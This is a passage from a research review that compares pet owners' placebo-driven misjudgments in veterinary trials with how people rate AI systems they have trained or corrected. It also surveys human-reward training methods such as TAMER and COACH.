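Veterinary trials can help fill this gap because researchers often ask owners how an animal is doing and also measure its condition with instruments. When some of the animals receive a placebo, researchers can see how often owners report an improvement that the instruments do not detect. Vets call this the caregiver placebo effect.

Conzemius and Evans (2012), in *Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis*, studied 58 arthritic dogs given a placebo in a drug trial. According to Whole Dog Journal's *Your Dog & The "Placebo Effect"*, the owners and the dogs' vets knew each dog had a 50% chance of being on a placebo, but not which dogs were. Over six weeks, they answered questionnaires about whether each dog had improved, stayed the same or got worse. The dogs also walked over a force platform, which measures how hard each leg pushes against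 the ground. A lame dog puts less weight on a sore leg, so a stronger push suggests that the leg has improved.

The force changed by less than 5% in 46 of the 58 dogs, rose by 5% or more in seven, and fell by 5% or more in five. Yet 29 of the owners, or half, said their dog's lameness had improved. At most seven of them had a dog that improved on the platform, so at least 22 of the 58 owners (38%) reported an improvement that the platform did not detect.

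The exact error rate is less certain. Conzemius and Evans counted an error when someone said a dog had improved but the force had not increased, or said a dog was unchanged but the force had fallen. Their abstract gives an error rate of 39.7% for owners, but SkeptVet's *Caregiver Placebo Effects* (2012) quotes a passage from the body of the article that gives 56.9%, and suggests that the abstract contains a mistake. The same passage gives the vets' error rate as 39.7% when they watched a dog walk, 44.8% when they watched it trot, and 43.1% when they pressed the joint to check for pain.

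The discrepancy matters because vets presumably love their patients less than the owners do. If owners were wrong 56.9% of the time, they did noticeably worse than the vets, and affection could be part of the reason. If the figure was 39.7%, they did no worse, so there is no difference for affection to explain. Either way, the vets made the error very often, so people can make it without a close bond with the animal. The errors also became more common as the trial went on, which suggests that knowing a case for longer did not correct people's impressions.

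Another trial suggests that owners are easier to mislead than vets. *Evaluation of the effect of cannabidiol administration*, a placebo-controlled trial of CBD in dogs with mobility problems, found that owners' ratings improved while the dogs were on the placebo, but the vets' assessments and the objective measurements did not clearly improve. Owners might be more hopeful than vets, but the two groups also answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attachment.

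### Later trials in cats and old dogs

Gruen, Dorman and Lascelles (2017), in *Caregiver placebo effect in analgesic clinical trials for cats*, pooled data on 96 cats with painful joints from five placebo-controlled trials. Depending on the trial, 54% to 74% of the cats on a placebo counted as treatment successes by their owners' ratings, compared with 10% to 63% by measured activity.

Owners were too optimistic overall, but they could tell to some extent which cats were doing better. Of the cats that counted as successes on their owners' ratings, 36% had also become sufficiently more active, compared with 19% of those that counted as failures. Activity is an imperfect measure of pain, since a cat might sleep as much as before but jump onto the bed more easily.

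In *Quantifying placebo and trial participation effects on cognitive outcome measures*, Simon, Russell and colleagues (2025) studied dogs over ten years old with signs of dementia. They followed 21 dogs that received placebo capsules in a trial of a supplement and 17 similar dogs in a study that only observed aging. All the owners filled in two questionnaires, CADES and CCDR, about symptoms such as disorientation and disturbed sleep. CADES picks up mild impairment, while CCDR aims to identify severe cases.

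Laboratory staff also tested the dogs away from their owners. They put a treat in a transparent cylinder and counted how often the dog went round to an open end instead of bumping into the side. They then closed the end the dog preferred and counted how often it used the other one. Finally, they timed how long the dog kept looking at a treat or at the person holding it.

| Average change over six months | Dogs on a placebo | Dogs under observation only |
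|---|---|---|
| CADES questionnaire (owner; lower is better) | −8.4 points | +6.1 points |
| CCDR questionnaire (owner; lower is better) | +0.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Cylinder test (laboratory; higher is better) | +8.6 percentage points | +2.0 percentage points |
| Cylinder test with preferred end closed (laboratory; higher is better) | +7.8 percentage points | +2.9 percentage points |
| Holding a gaze (laboratory; higher is better) | −0.6 seconds | +4.2 seconds |

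The two groups differed significantly only on CADES. On that scale, owners who thought their dog might be on a real supplement reported a large improvement within a month that was still present after six months. On CCDR, the same owners reported a smaller improvement that had disappeared by three months. Simon and colleagues point out that owners filling in CADES rate behavior over the previous six months, which is harder to recall objectively, whereas on CCDR they rate more recent behavior or make a specific comparison with six months earlier. An owner's optimism can apparently influence answers more when the question is vague.

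The owners in the observational study had no obvious reason to love their dogs less than the owners in the trial did, but they reported a decline. This suggests that affection alone does not make people overlook an animal's deterioration, and that the prospect of a treatment matters more. The comparison is not conclusive, because Simon and colleagues did not assign owners to the two groups at random. People who sign up for a supplement trial may already be more optimistic, and the dogs in the trial also had more check-ups.

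### Hope, expectation and natural fluctuation

Other findings also point to expectation. Whole Dog Journal describes an early study of dogs with bad hips, in which the owners who reported the most improvement on a placebo were those who felt certain their dog was getting the real treatment. However, seeing an improvement might have made them certain. *Frunevetmab, a felinized anti‐nerve growth factor monoclonal antibody* reports a trial of an arthritis drug for cats in which the placebo effect was larger than in earlier trials of the same drug. The researchers suggest that owners and vets may have expected more because the earlier results had been good.

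Hope is related to expectation, but an owner can hope for a recovery that she does not expect. Whole Dog Journal suggests that people may also see an improvement because they have spent time and money on a treatment, which resembles the effort justification that Norton and colleagues considered. If so, someone who had paid for ten sessions of physiotherapy would be more inclined to see progress than someone who had paid for one. The placebo trials cannot confirm this because they did not vary how much time or money owners had spent.

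Natural fluctuation can produce a real improvement unrelated to the treatment. Muñana, Zhang and Patterson (2010), in *Placebo effect in canine epilepsy trials*, reanalyzed three trials involving 34 dogs. According to Whole Dog Journal, 79% of owners whose dogs were on a placebo reported fewer seizures, and 29% reported that the number had fallen by more than half. Owners are most likely to seek help when seizures are unusually frequent, and a more normal month tends to follow an unusually bad one, an effect called regression to the mean. The owners may have counted the seizures correctly and been wrong only about why there were fewer.

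Fluctuation is a weaker explanation for the lame dogs, because a real improvement should have appeared on the force platform as well. It might still explain some of the disagreement between owners and the platform, since an owner sees the dog every day at home, but the platform records a few steps at a clinic. A dog could have had a good week and then a bad morning. Experts also disagree about whether the force measurements themselves showed a placebo effect. One team suggested that they had, and Moreau, Lussier and colleagues (2013) challenged this in *Does a placebo effect really occur in dogs afflicted by hip osteoarthritis*.

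A hopeful owner may also take better care of the dog, for instance by walking it more regularly, so that it really improves. Researchers call this placebo-by-proxy. Simon and colleagues doubt that it happened in their trial, because the effect should also have raised the laboratory scores, which did not change significantly.

Owners who are attached to their dogs and have agreed to try a remedy do not always show the caregiver placebo effect. *An un-commissioned randomized, placebo-controlled double-blind study* tested fish oil on arthritic dogs. Only 31.4% of owners in the placebo group guessed that their dog was getting the oil, compared with 60.6% of owners whose dogs were getting it. Owners in the placebo group also reported no significant improvement in lameness.

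### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like these owners, a person who corrects an AI assistant both applies the treatment and judges whether it worked. If she adds a line to her assistant's notes telling it to stop suggesting recipes with meat, and the next three recipes are vegetarian, she will probably conclude that the correction worked. But the assistant might have suggested those recipes anyway. She is also most likely to correct the assistant after an especially bad answer, and the next answer would probably have been better without the correction.

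An assistant is easier to check than a dog, however. An owner can't see a dog's pain directly or go back to look at last month's limp, but the woman can reread the assistant's answers. She could also ask for recipes with and without the new line in the notes and compare the results. Corrections to an assistant often work, so she can reasonably expect an improvement, whereas the owners in the placebo groups were hoping for something the capsules could not provide.

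The comparison with pet owners is closest when someone judges whether a model has improved since they last worked on it. A developer who has spent a month reducing a model's tendency to flatter people expects the new version to flatter less, just as an owner expects a dog's limp to ease after six weeks of tablets. The comparison is much weaker for a contractor who judges two answers without knowing which version produced either, because she has no reason to expect one to be better.

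The trials also do not show how much of the owners' error came from love for the animal. They were designed to test drugs and supplements, so they did not compare devoted owners with indifferent ones. The vets' errors and the more pessimistic reports from the observational study both suggest that expectation can mislead people even when affection plays little part.

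## Do people misjudge an AI they have trained?

A few teams have checked people's opinions of AI systems they shaped against measurements, much as the placebo trials checked owners' opinions of their dogs, and the results conflict. In two studies, people's good opinions of agents they had shaped seemed to have little to do with how well the agents performed. But in experiments with a comparison group, people who corrected a system usually judged its accuracy much as others did, and sometimes more harshly.

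Ideally, studies of this question would measure the own-model effect, which is the extra rating a person gives a model because they trained it, after allowing for the model's quality and the person's general leniency. Suppose a trainer gives her model eight out of ten and an outsider gives it seven. If she usually rates other people's models half a point higher than the outsider does, the own-model effect is the remaining half point. None of the studies below measured the effect this directly.

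### Good opinions of agents that may not deserve them

Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024), in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*, had about 350 people train agents to play Tetris. Participants trained one agent for the ordinary game, in which players clear full rows, and another for an unfamiliar version in which they clear full columns, with up to 20 minutes for each. After every move they could press a key to encourage or discourage it, and the agent adjusted at once. They could also speed up the game to see how the agent played on its own. Afterwards, the researchers had each agent play 1,000 pieces and calculated its average points per piece.

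Participants rated how trustworthy they found AI before the experiment and how trustworthy they found their own agent after training it. Those whose trust rose more were more satisfied with their agent's performance, with a correlation of .50 in the row game and .66 in the column game. But the rise in trust did not correlate significantly with the agent's score.

Because of its design, the study is weak evidence that trainers cannot tell a good agent from a bad one. Dalangin and colleagues deliberately built agents that were hard to train badly. They had already worked out which features of the game an agent should take into account, and participants' feedback set only the 47 numbers that determined how much each feature counted. The researchers compare this to a meal kit, which turns out much the same for anyone who follows the instructions. If nearly all the agents played about equally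 well, participants had few differences in quality to notice.

People may have noticed larger differences. The features suited the row game better than the column game, and trust rose less in the column game. But people also found the column game harder to play, which could have lowered their opinion of the agent.

The trust measure is also hard to interpret, because participants rated AI in general the first time and a Tetris agent the second time. Someone who distrusts chatbots but not a Tetris program would show a rise in trust without having trained anything.

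Dalangin and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather use their own agent or a pre-trained one, and treated a preference for their own agent as a sign of psychological ownership. In the row game, trust rose by 1.24 points on a five-point scale among people who preferred their own agent and by 0.53 among the others. In the column game, it rose by 0.70 in the first group and fell by 0.41 in the second. People who preferred their own agent did not have higher average scores, so better play does not seem to explain their choice. But participants could have preferred their own agent simply because they had watched it play and knew nothing about the alternative.

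The main weakness is that the study had no comparison group of people who used an agent they had not trained. Dalangin and colleagues acknowledge that without one, they cannot be sure that training caused any of these results. They also did not ask participants to guess their agent's score, so the study cannot show that anyone overestimated it.

Dalangin and colleagues present the lack of a link between trust and performance as an advantage, because a developer could gain users' trust by letting them take part in training, without much risk to the system. For someone who relies on those users' ratings, the same result would be a warning, because users could come to trust the system more even though it had not improved.

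Fell's study of household energy agents comes closer to showing a mistaken belief, because he could compare what participants thought of their agents with how the agents answered new questions. Ten participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. Agents and their humans rarely took completely opposite views but often disagreed more moderately.

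The disagreements followed a pattern. Unlike people, who sometimes chose a neutral answer, the agents always took a side, and they were more likely to express strong support or opposition. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its human took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the human opposed it. The humans worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents emphasized the benefits to the grid. A participant who saw only one agent could not have noticed that all the agents leaned the same way.

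Fell suggests that participants thought so well of their agents partly because they had seen few tests, most of which had ended well. If an agent gave a poor answer in the interview, its description was revised and it tried the same scenario again. For example, one participant opposed a discounted energy tariff for people struggling with their bills, but the agent did not rule the idea out until this opinion was added to its description. The agent then opposed a new proposal that involved such a tariff, although the participant was neutral about it. The revision had corrected one answer but had not made the agent reliable at predicting the participant's views.

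Fell also points to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see a vague description as an accurate account of themselves, as in a psychic reading. Participants may also have wanted the agent to sound like the person they would like to be. One participant supported limits on when people could use a discounted tariff, partly to discourage them from watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it might be for households to change their habits, and the participant praised it for capturing "everything that I would want".

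Finally, participants may have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to make it. They tended to be excited when it agreed with them and disappointed when it did not, so they may have remembered its successes better than its failures. This would be an example of the IKEA effect, but the study cannot separate it from the other causes. Almost all the participants liked the first draft of their description before they had corrected anything, so part of their good opinion came before most of the work. A group that received ready-made agents might have been just as pleased.

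Fell cautions that the participants' unsettled views were not a fixed standard for judging the agents, and that some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. This makes it hard to say how much any one participant overrated an agent. The stronger evidence of a problem is that the agents' answers were so similar even though the people they represented differed.

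### Correcting mistakes can lower a person's opinion

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that involvement instead reduced users' trust. Their 153 participants, paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, reviewed 90 images with boxes drawn around human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand but presented them as the work of an AI system. Every participant saw 18 images with mistakes.

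About half the participants corrected the system's mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 images, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly updated. The other participants only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

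The people who made corrections estimated the system's accuracy to be lower and trusted it less than those who did not. Both effects were small. Whether someone made corrections accounted for roughly 3.5% of the variation in how far their accuracy estimates were from the truth, and about 5% of the variation in trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that making corrections lowered people's trust in the system, regardless of whether it got better or worse. They had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to respond to their corrections. Its accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third for some participants, while for others it fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. Participants noticed these changes. Among those who made corrections, people who saw accuracy rise were more confident that the system was using their feedback than people who saw it stay the same.

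Honeycutt and colleagues say the likely explanation is that people remember mistakes better when they have to fix them. They also suggest that participants may have found the corrections a nuisance, which recalls the students who rated a robot lower if they had struggled to set it up.

The people who made corrections differed from the others in two ways: they did more work on the mistakes, and they believed that the system was learning from their feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), by the same researchers, separates these two factors. The first of its three experiments used the face detector again, with 107 people. Some corrected boxes and others only marked images right or wrong. In each group, some believed that the system was learning from their feedback and others did not. The detector's accuracy was 80%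 in every round.

Participants' belief that the system was learning had no significant effect on their estimates of its accuracy, their trust in it, or how much they thought it had changed. But the belief may have been weak, since those who had heard that the system would update gave an average rating of only 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

In Honeycutt and colleagues' new experiment, people who corrected boxes did not differ significantly from the others in their trust or their estimates of accuracy, although the difference in estimates was borderline (p = 0.050). The only significant difference was on a question at the end, where those who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. In the paper's abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively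 correct answer, but this describes the 2020 experiment better than the new one.

The new experiment also does not independently confirm the old one, because two of its four groups are made up of participants from 2020. The evidence that correcting a system lowers people's opinion of its accuracy therefore comes mainly from one experiment. Honeycutt and colleagues do cite work by Iuzzolino and others in which people who corrected a system's errors also came to distrust it.

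### Improvement that did not happen

For their other two experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues replaced the faces with passages from history and computer science textbooks. A system guessed the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its guess. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the guesses and rated the words, and some did both and also chose a better list of words. The subject of a passage is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which words reveal it, so the researchers thought that choosing words would feel to participants more like teaching the system to think as they did than like repairing a fault.

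The kind of feedback people gave did not significantly affect how much they trusted the system or how accurate they thought it was. This was true for 144 Mechanical Turk workers and, in the final experiment, for 94 computing students who saw the passages in varying orders.

Participants made a different mistake in thinking that the system had improved. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but the workers' estimates of its accuracy rose with every round, and the students' estimates were higher in the third round than in the first.

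The owners of the lame dogs similarly saw progress that the force platform did not detect. But participants who gave the system no feedback also saw an improvement, even though nothing they had heard suggested that it would change. Pride in having taught it therefore cannot be the main cause. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually came to accept the system's reasoning as they saw more of its highlighted words. Participants may also just have got used to the task.

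Without the participants who gave no feedback, the result would have looked like a clear case of trainers overestimating their own influence. Studies like Dalangin's or Fell's, in which every participant shapes an agent, cannot rule out this kind of drift.

### More trust, lower accuracy ratings

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, found that involvement can raise trust and lower perceived accuracy at the same time. They ran two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's emails about hockey and baseball, and reviewed a model's labels for 20 emails to decide whether the model would help. One experiment used a weak model, which was 76.5% accurate on a large set of test emails, and the other used a strong model, which was 94.4% accurate.

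Some participants gave the model no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its labels, and some told it the three most useful words in each email. Half of all participants also saw which words the model had relied on. The researchers explained that the model would learn from any feedback only after all 20 emails, so participants judged the same labels whether or not they gave feedback.

With the weak model, people who gave either kind of feedback trusted the model more and felt less frustrated than people who gave none. Yet those who gave feedback in words rated the model less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. Whether involvement appears to make people overrate or underrate a model may therefore depend on whether a study asks about trust or accuracy.

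The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Participants said whether they *would* trust the model to sort their boss's emails, and those who had given feedback expected it to have learned something by then. The accuracy question was whether the model *is* able to tell the two sports apart. A person could reasonably think that the model was poor but would improve once it learned from her corrections.

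Someone who expected the feedback to improve the weak model would have been right. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, the model's average accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words. At least some of the extra trust was therefore justified, although such an expectation can easily look like bias.

People who had given no feedback were also optimistic, though they had less reason to be. When asked about an email that the weak model had mislabeled, 53% of them thought the model would now label it correctly, compared with 82% of those who had given feedback. Several said this was because these programs get better with use.

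With the strong model, feedback had no overall effect on trust, frustration or perceived accuracy. People who supplied words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who neither supplied words nor saw the model's. People who supplied words again expected more improvement than the others, but this time the model had little room to improve, and their words raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. They may have overestimated the effect of their teaching, although the question only asked whether the model would do better or worse, not by how much.

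### How the studies compare

| Study | People and time | What participants did | Comparison group | Trust | Judgment of accuracy or fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalangin and colleagues | About 350; up to 20 minutes per agent | Rewarded Tetris moves; the agent learned | None | Rose with satisfaction | Nobody estimated the score; trust did not track it |
| Fell | 12; one-hour interview and surveys | Refined an agent that answered for them | None | Often high | 10 strongly agreed it represented them; mixed match on new scenarios |
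| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | 153; 14 minutes | Corrected face boxes; no real learning | People who marked images right or wrong | Lower | Lower |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | 107; 11 minutes | Corrected face boxes; no real learning | People who marked images right or wrong | No significant difference | No significant difference in estimates, but saw more decline |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, text | 144 and 94; 19 and 24 minutes | Corrected subjects or chose words; no real learning | People who gave no feedback | No significant difference | No significant difference; all groups saw false improvement |
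| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | 178 analyzed; 23 minutes | Corrected labels or chose words; no learning during the session | People who gave no feedback | Higher | Lower among those who chose words |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | 180; 23 minutes | Corrected labels or chose words; no learning during the session | People who gave no feedback | No overall difference | No significant difference |

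The studies in which people actually changed an agent had no comparison group. The experiments that had one used systems that did not learn, and led participants to think that they were training the system or soon would be. This avoided a confound, because if the feedback had improved the system, the people who gave it would have rated a better system than everyone else did. But it also meant that no participant could see their own teaching improve the system.

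Participants gave their opinions on questionnaires, separately from the feedback they gave the systems. In the experiment with the weak model, 91% of the labels that participants reported to the researchers were correct, 1% were wrong, and the rest were "not sure". People who misjudge a system as a whole can therefore still give it accurate individual corrections, at least when each one has an obvious right answer.

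### Why the results differ

People's memory of the system's errors could explain much of the pattern. With the face detector, an image it got right needed only a click, but each mistake took some work to fix, so people who made corrections spent extra time on the system's failures. In the text experiments, people chose better words even for passages the system had classified correctly, so their extra work was not limited to mistakes, and ratings did not fall. The results with the strong email model also fit this explanation, since it mislabeled only two of the 20 emails and people had few mistakes to remember.

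The weak email model is harder to explain in this way. People chose words for every email, whether or not its label was right, and still rated the model as less accurate than did people who gave no feedback. Choosing words may have made them think harder about what a good classifier should detect. None of these experiments tested what people remembered, so the explanation is still a guess.

Honeycutt and colleagues put more weight on whether the task is objective or subjective. They argue that giving feedback feels like fixing a faulty machine when only one answer can be right, but like bringing the machine closer to one's own thinking when opinions can differ. This would explain why correcting faces seemed to do more damage than choosing words, and why Fell's participants, who were teaching an agent their own preferences, were so positive.

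The email experiment suggests the opposite. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is a matter of fact, yet people who corrected those labels trusted the weak model more than did people who gave no feedback. The people who lowered their opinion of its accuracy were those who chose words, the more subjective task. The face and text experiments also differed in more than subjectivity. As Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge, the text system showed some of its reasoning and the face detector did not, and they never varied subjectivity on its own.

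Whether people want to give feedback may matter as much as what the feedback is about. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study by Parra and Brusilovsky of a system that recommended research papers. Users who could adjust how the system weighed different sources of advice found the same recommendations more relevant. This is perhaps the clearest sign that control can raise people's opinion of identical output, although relevance is partly a matter of taste. Participants in the face and text experiments, by contrast, had to give whatever feedback the researchers asked for. A user who corrects an assistant to make it suit her may feel more like someone adjusting her own recommendations than like a worker told to fix boxes.

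Another possible explanation is that people need to see their teaching succeed before they overvalue the result. Similarly, students who built a Lego set valued it more only if it stayed in one piece. The Tetris agents started with every weight at zero, and participants could watch them learn to play. Fell's participants could keep revising until the agent gave a better answer. The people who corrected faces usually saw much less improvement from their corrections.

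The 2020 experiment partly tests this idea, because some participants saw the number of images with mistakes fall from nine in the first round to three in the last. People who had corrected the faces still did not trust the system more than people who had only marked the images. But only about 50 participants saw this improvement, and they were split between the two kinds of feedback, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The improvement was also unrelated to what anyone had corrected, whereas a Tetris player might see the agent stop making the move she had discouraged.

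Effort alone does not seem to produce a sense of ownership. *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a study of AI-generated behavior-change apps, found that people felt more ownership of an app tailored to their profile than of an untailored one. Helping to write the app made the task more mentally demanding and lowered their sense of ownership. The researchers suggest that people identify with an app when they recognize their own values in it, whether or not they worked on it. This would fit Fell's participants, who mostly liked the description of themselves before they had corrected it. However, the study tested apps rather than models people had trained, and it did not show that people with a stronger sense of ownership misjudged how well their app worked.

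### Minutes of effort and months of attachment

How long people are involved might also matter, but these studies covered too narrow a range to show how. The experiments with comparison groups lasted 11 to 24 minutes on average. Within those sessions, opinions did not change in a consistent direction with more exposure, since people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text system was getting better.

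Sessions this short can test whether a little effort changes someone's judgment, but they can hardly test attachment. A worker who reviews 90 images and moves on to another job has little reason to form a bond with the system, and the researchers did not look for one. Honeycutt and colleagues took their trust statements from a questionnaire that also covers personal attachment, but the three they chose were only about whether the system was reliable, as good as a competent person, and easy to follow. Dalangin and colleagues inferred ownership from a single choice between two agents, and they call for research in settings where stronger bonds could form.

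Correcting an assistant over a long period could plausibly make a person either a harsher judge of it or a more forgiving one. Someone who has done this for several weeks has had far more practice at finding the assistant's faults than anyone in these experiments. She has also seen many of her corrections work, has chosen to carry on, and will have to keep using the assistant afterwards. To find out how her judgment changes, a study would need to follow people like her for months and compare them with people who used equally good assistants that someone else had trained.

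## How trainers' feedback shifts while the model is learning

Most of the studies of trained systems asked for people's opinions by questionnaire, separately from the corrections they had made. A person who trains an agent by live reward gives her opinion during training, and the agent learns from it. Such a trainer may praise a behavior at one time and punish it at another without having any bond with the agent. Most of the evidence comes from studies of game characters and small robots between 2006 and 2019, which produced many ideas about how people give feedback to AI.

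### Training an agent by live reward

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", introduced a popular method for this kind of training. The trainer only signals approval or disapproval, and does not need to know how to program. An agent trained this way learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents of the time that learned without a trainer.

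*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an agent that predicts how much reward its trainer would give for each action it could take, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer then gives a reward, the agent adjusts its predictions to reduce the difference between that reward and the one it predicted. If she gives none, the agent leaves its predictions unchanged, because she may not be paying attention or may have left.

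For example, an agent might predict a reward of 1 for moving left and 0.5 for moving right. It moves left, and the trainer gives it −1. Its prediction for moving left falls, and after a few more punishments it drops below 0.5, so the agent tries moving right.

Most agents that learn from rewards try to maximize their total reward over time, but a TAMER agent pursues only the next reward. Knox and Stone designed it this way because they assume that the trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. They treat the trainer's reward as a label that means roughly "that was good" or "that was bad" and depends only on the situation and the action. A good move should therefore earn the same reward in the first minute of training as in the twentieth.

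Knox and Stone suspected that this last assumption was wrong. They thought a trainer would probably raise her standards as the agent improved, making her rewards a "moving target". They had not tested this, but they recommended learning methods that could keep adjusting if it happened.

A trainer who is equally generous about everything does little harm under this method. If she adds one point to every reward, the best action still has the highest prediction. Generosity is riskier at the start of training, when the agent has tried few actions. If the agent begins by predicting zero for every action, a generous reward for a mediocre first action will raise its prediction above those of all the untried ones, and the agent will keep repeating it until the trainer objects.

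### More praise than punishment

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found that trainers tend to be generous at the start. In the study, 18 people trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, dragging the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could later do alone, so they had a reason to teach well. On average, 69.8% of the rewards they gave were positive.

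Most participants gave Sophie more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation, that participants gave more praise because Sophie was improving. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the robot as a social being that needed encouragement, or felt bad about punishing it. Several participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback.

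The trainers may also have stopped punishing Sophie because punishment did not seem to work. Sophie's learning method did not produce an immediate reaction to either kind of reward, so the robot could have seemed to be ignoring the punishment. The study did not test any of these explanations.

Participants could attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 gave a positive reward to the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with the object yet, so these participants must have been hinting that Sophie should pick it up rather than judging its actions, even though the instructions described the messages as feedback. The 69.8% figure therefore probably overstates how lenient participants were. Thomaz and colleagues also did not report what share of Sophie's actions deserved praise, so their results do not show what share of positive rewards would have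 been fair.

### Why feedback becomes less frequent

Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback as training went on, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. Participants said they gave more once they realized their feedback was helping. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) report in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that trainers in several later TAMER studies did the opposite, giving plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. The paper suggests that people may get tired of pressing buttons.

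Trainers may also stop giving feedback because the agent no longer needs correcting. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), according to Li and colleagues, Knox, Glass and colleagues made the agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. The trainers then gave more feedback, although the agents ended up performing worse. Tiredness alone does not easily explain the increase, because a tired trainer would have little reason to start giving more feedback again. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) also found that people teach differently when the robot makes errors.

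A trainer's silence can mean that she is satisfied, is bored or has left the room. A TAMER agent ignores silence, which avoids some of the problem. But if a developer counted praise to measure how well an agent was doing, the agent's score would fall just as it mastered the task.

### The same walk, praised or punished

The frequency of feedback is only indirect evidence that trainers' standards change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) tested directly whether people judge the same action differently depending on what came before. An agent's policy is its current way of behaving, so policy-dependent feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving as well as on the action being judged.

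MacGlashan and colleagues had participants on Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

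After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "do nothing" in the middle. Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers had programmed all three walks in advance, so the participants' feedback did not change them.

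MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback people gave for the first step of the third walk, which was the same in all three groups.

| How the dog behaved in the first two walks | Average feedback for the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it if the dog had been alright or good. Feedback for the formerly bad dogs differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual reactions varied widely. For the formerly bad dogs, the average feedback was well below the median, which suggests that a minority punished the dog even though it had improved.

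The participants spent only three short walks with a cartoon dog, so affection probably does not explain the difference. Some of them may have been pleased with their own teaching, because they had scolded a misbehaving dog and then seen it avoid the green squares. The experiment cannot separate this satisfaction from credit for the dog's progress. A comparison group that watched someone else train the dog would have helped.

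### Reading feedback as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues do not regard policy-dependent feedback as a fault in the trainer. They point out that it can be a good way to teach. A trainer can reward a poor learner for a clumsy attempt, then withhold the reward once the learner can do better. They argue that the agent should treat her feedback as a comparison with its usual behavior, which they represent with a quantity called the advantage:

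A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here, *s* is the agent's situation and *a* is its action. Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as usual, with later rewards normally counting for a little less. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, A(s,a), is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behavior.

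Suppose two trainers agree that an action is worth 5. The one used to behavior worth 3 gives it 5 − 3 = +2, and the one used to behavior worth 7 gives it 5 − 7 = −2. If the first trainer's agent keeps taking this action, its usual behavior will come to be worth 5, and the reward will shrink to zero. This would explain why trainers give less praise to an agent that has learned its task.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into a training method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. The method does not store each reward as an estimate of how good the action is.

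They illustrated the difference with a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they first trained it to stay still for the ball, giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large total, and then trained it to drive forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, so they gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward. The reward was smaller than the agent had predicted, so the agent lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have made the robot more likely to do so again.

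COACH learned all five behaviors that MacGlashan and colleagues tried on the robot, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, one of the researchers did the training and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed to handle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later extended the method to neural networks, which learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

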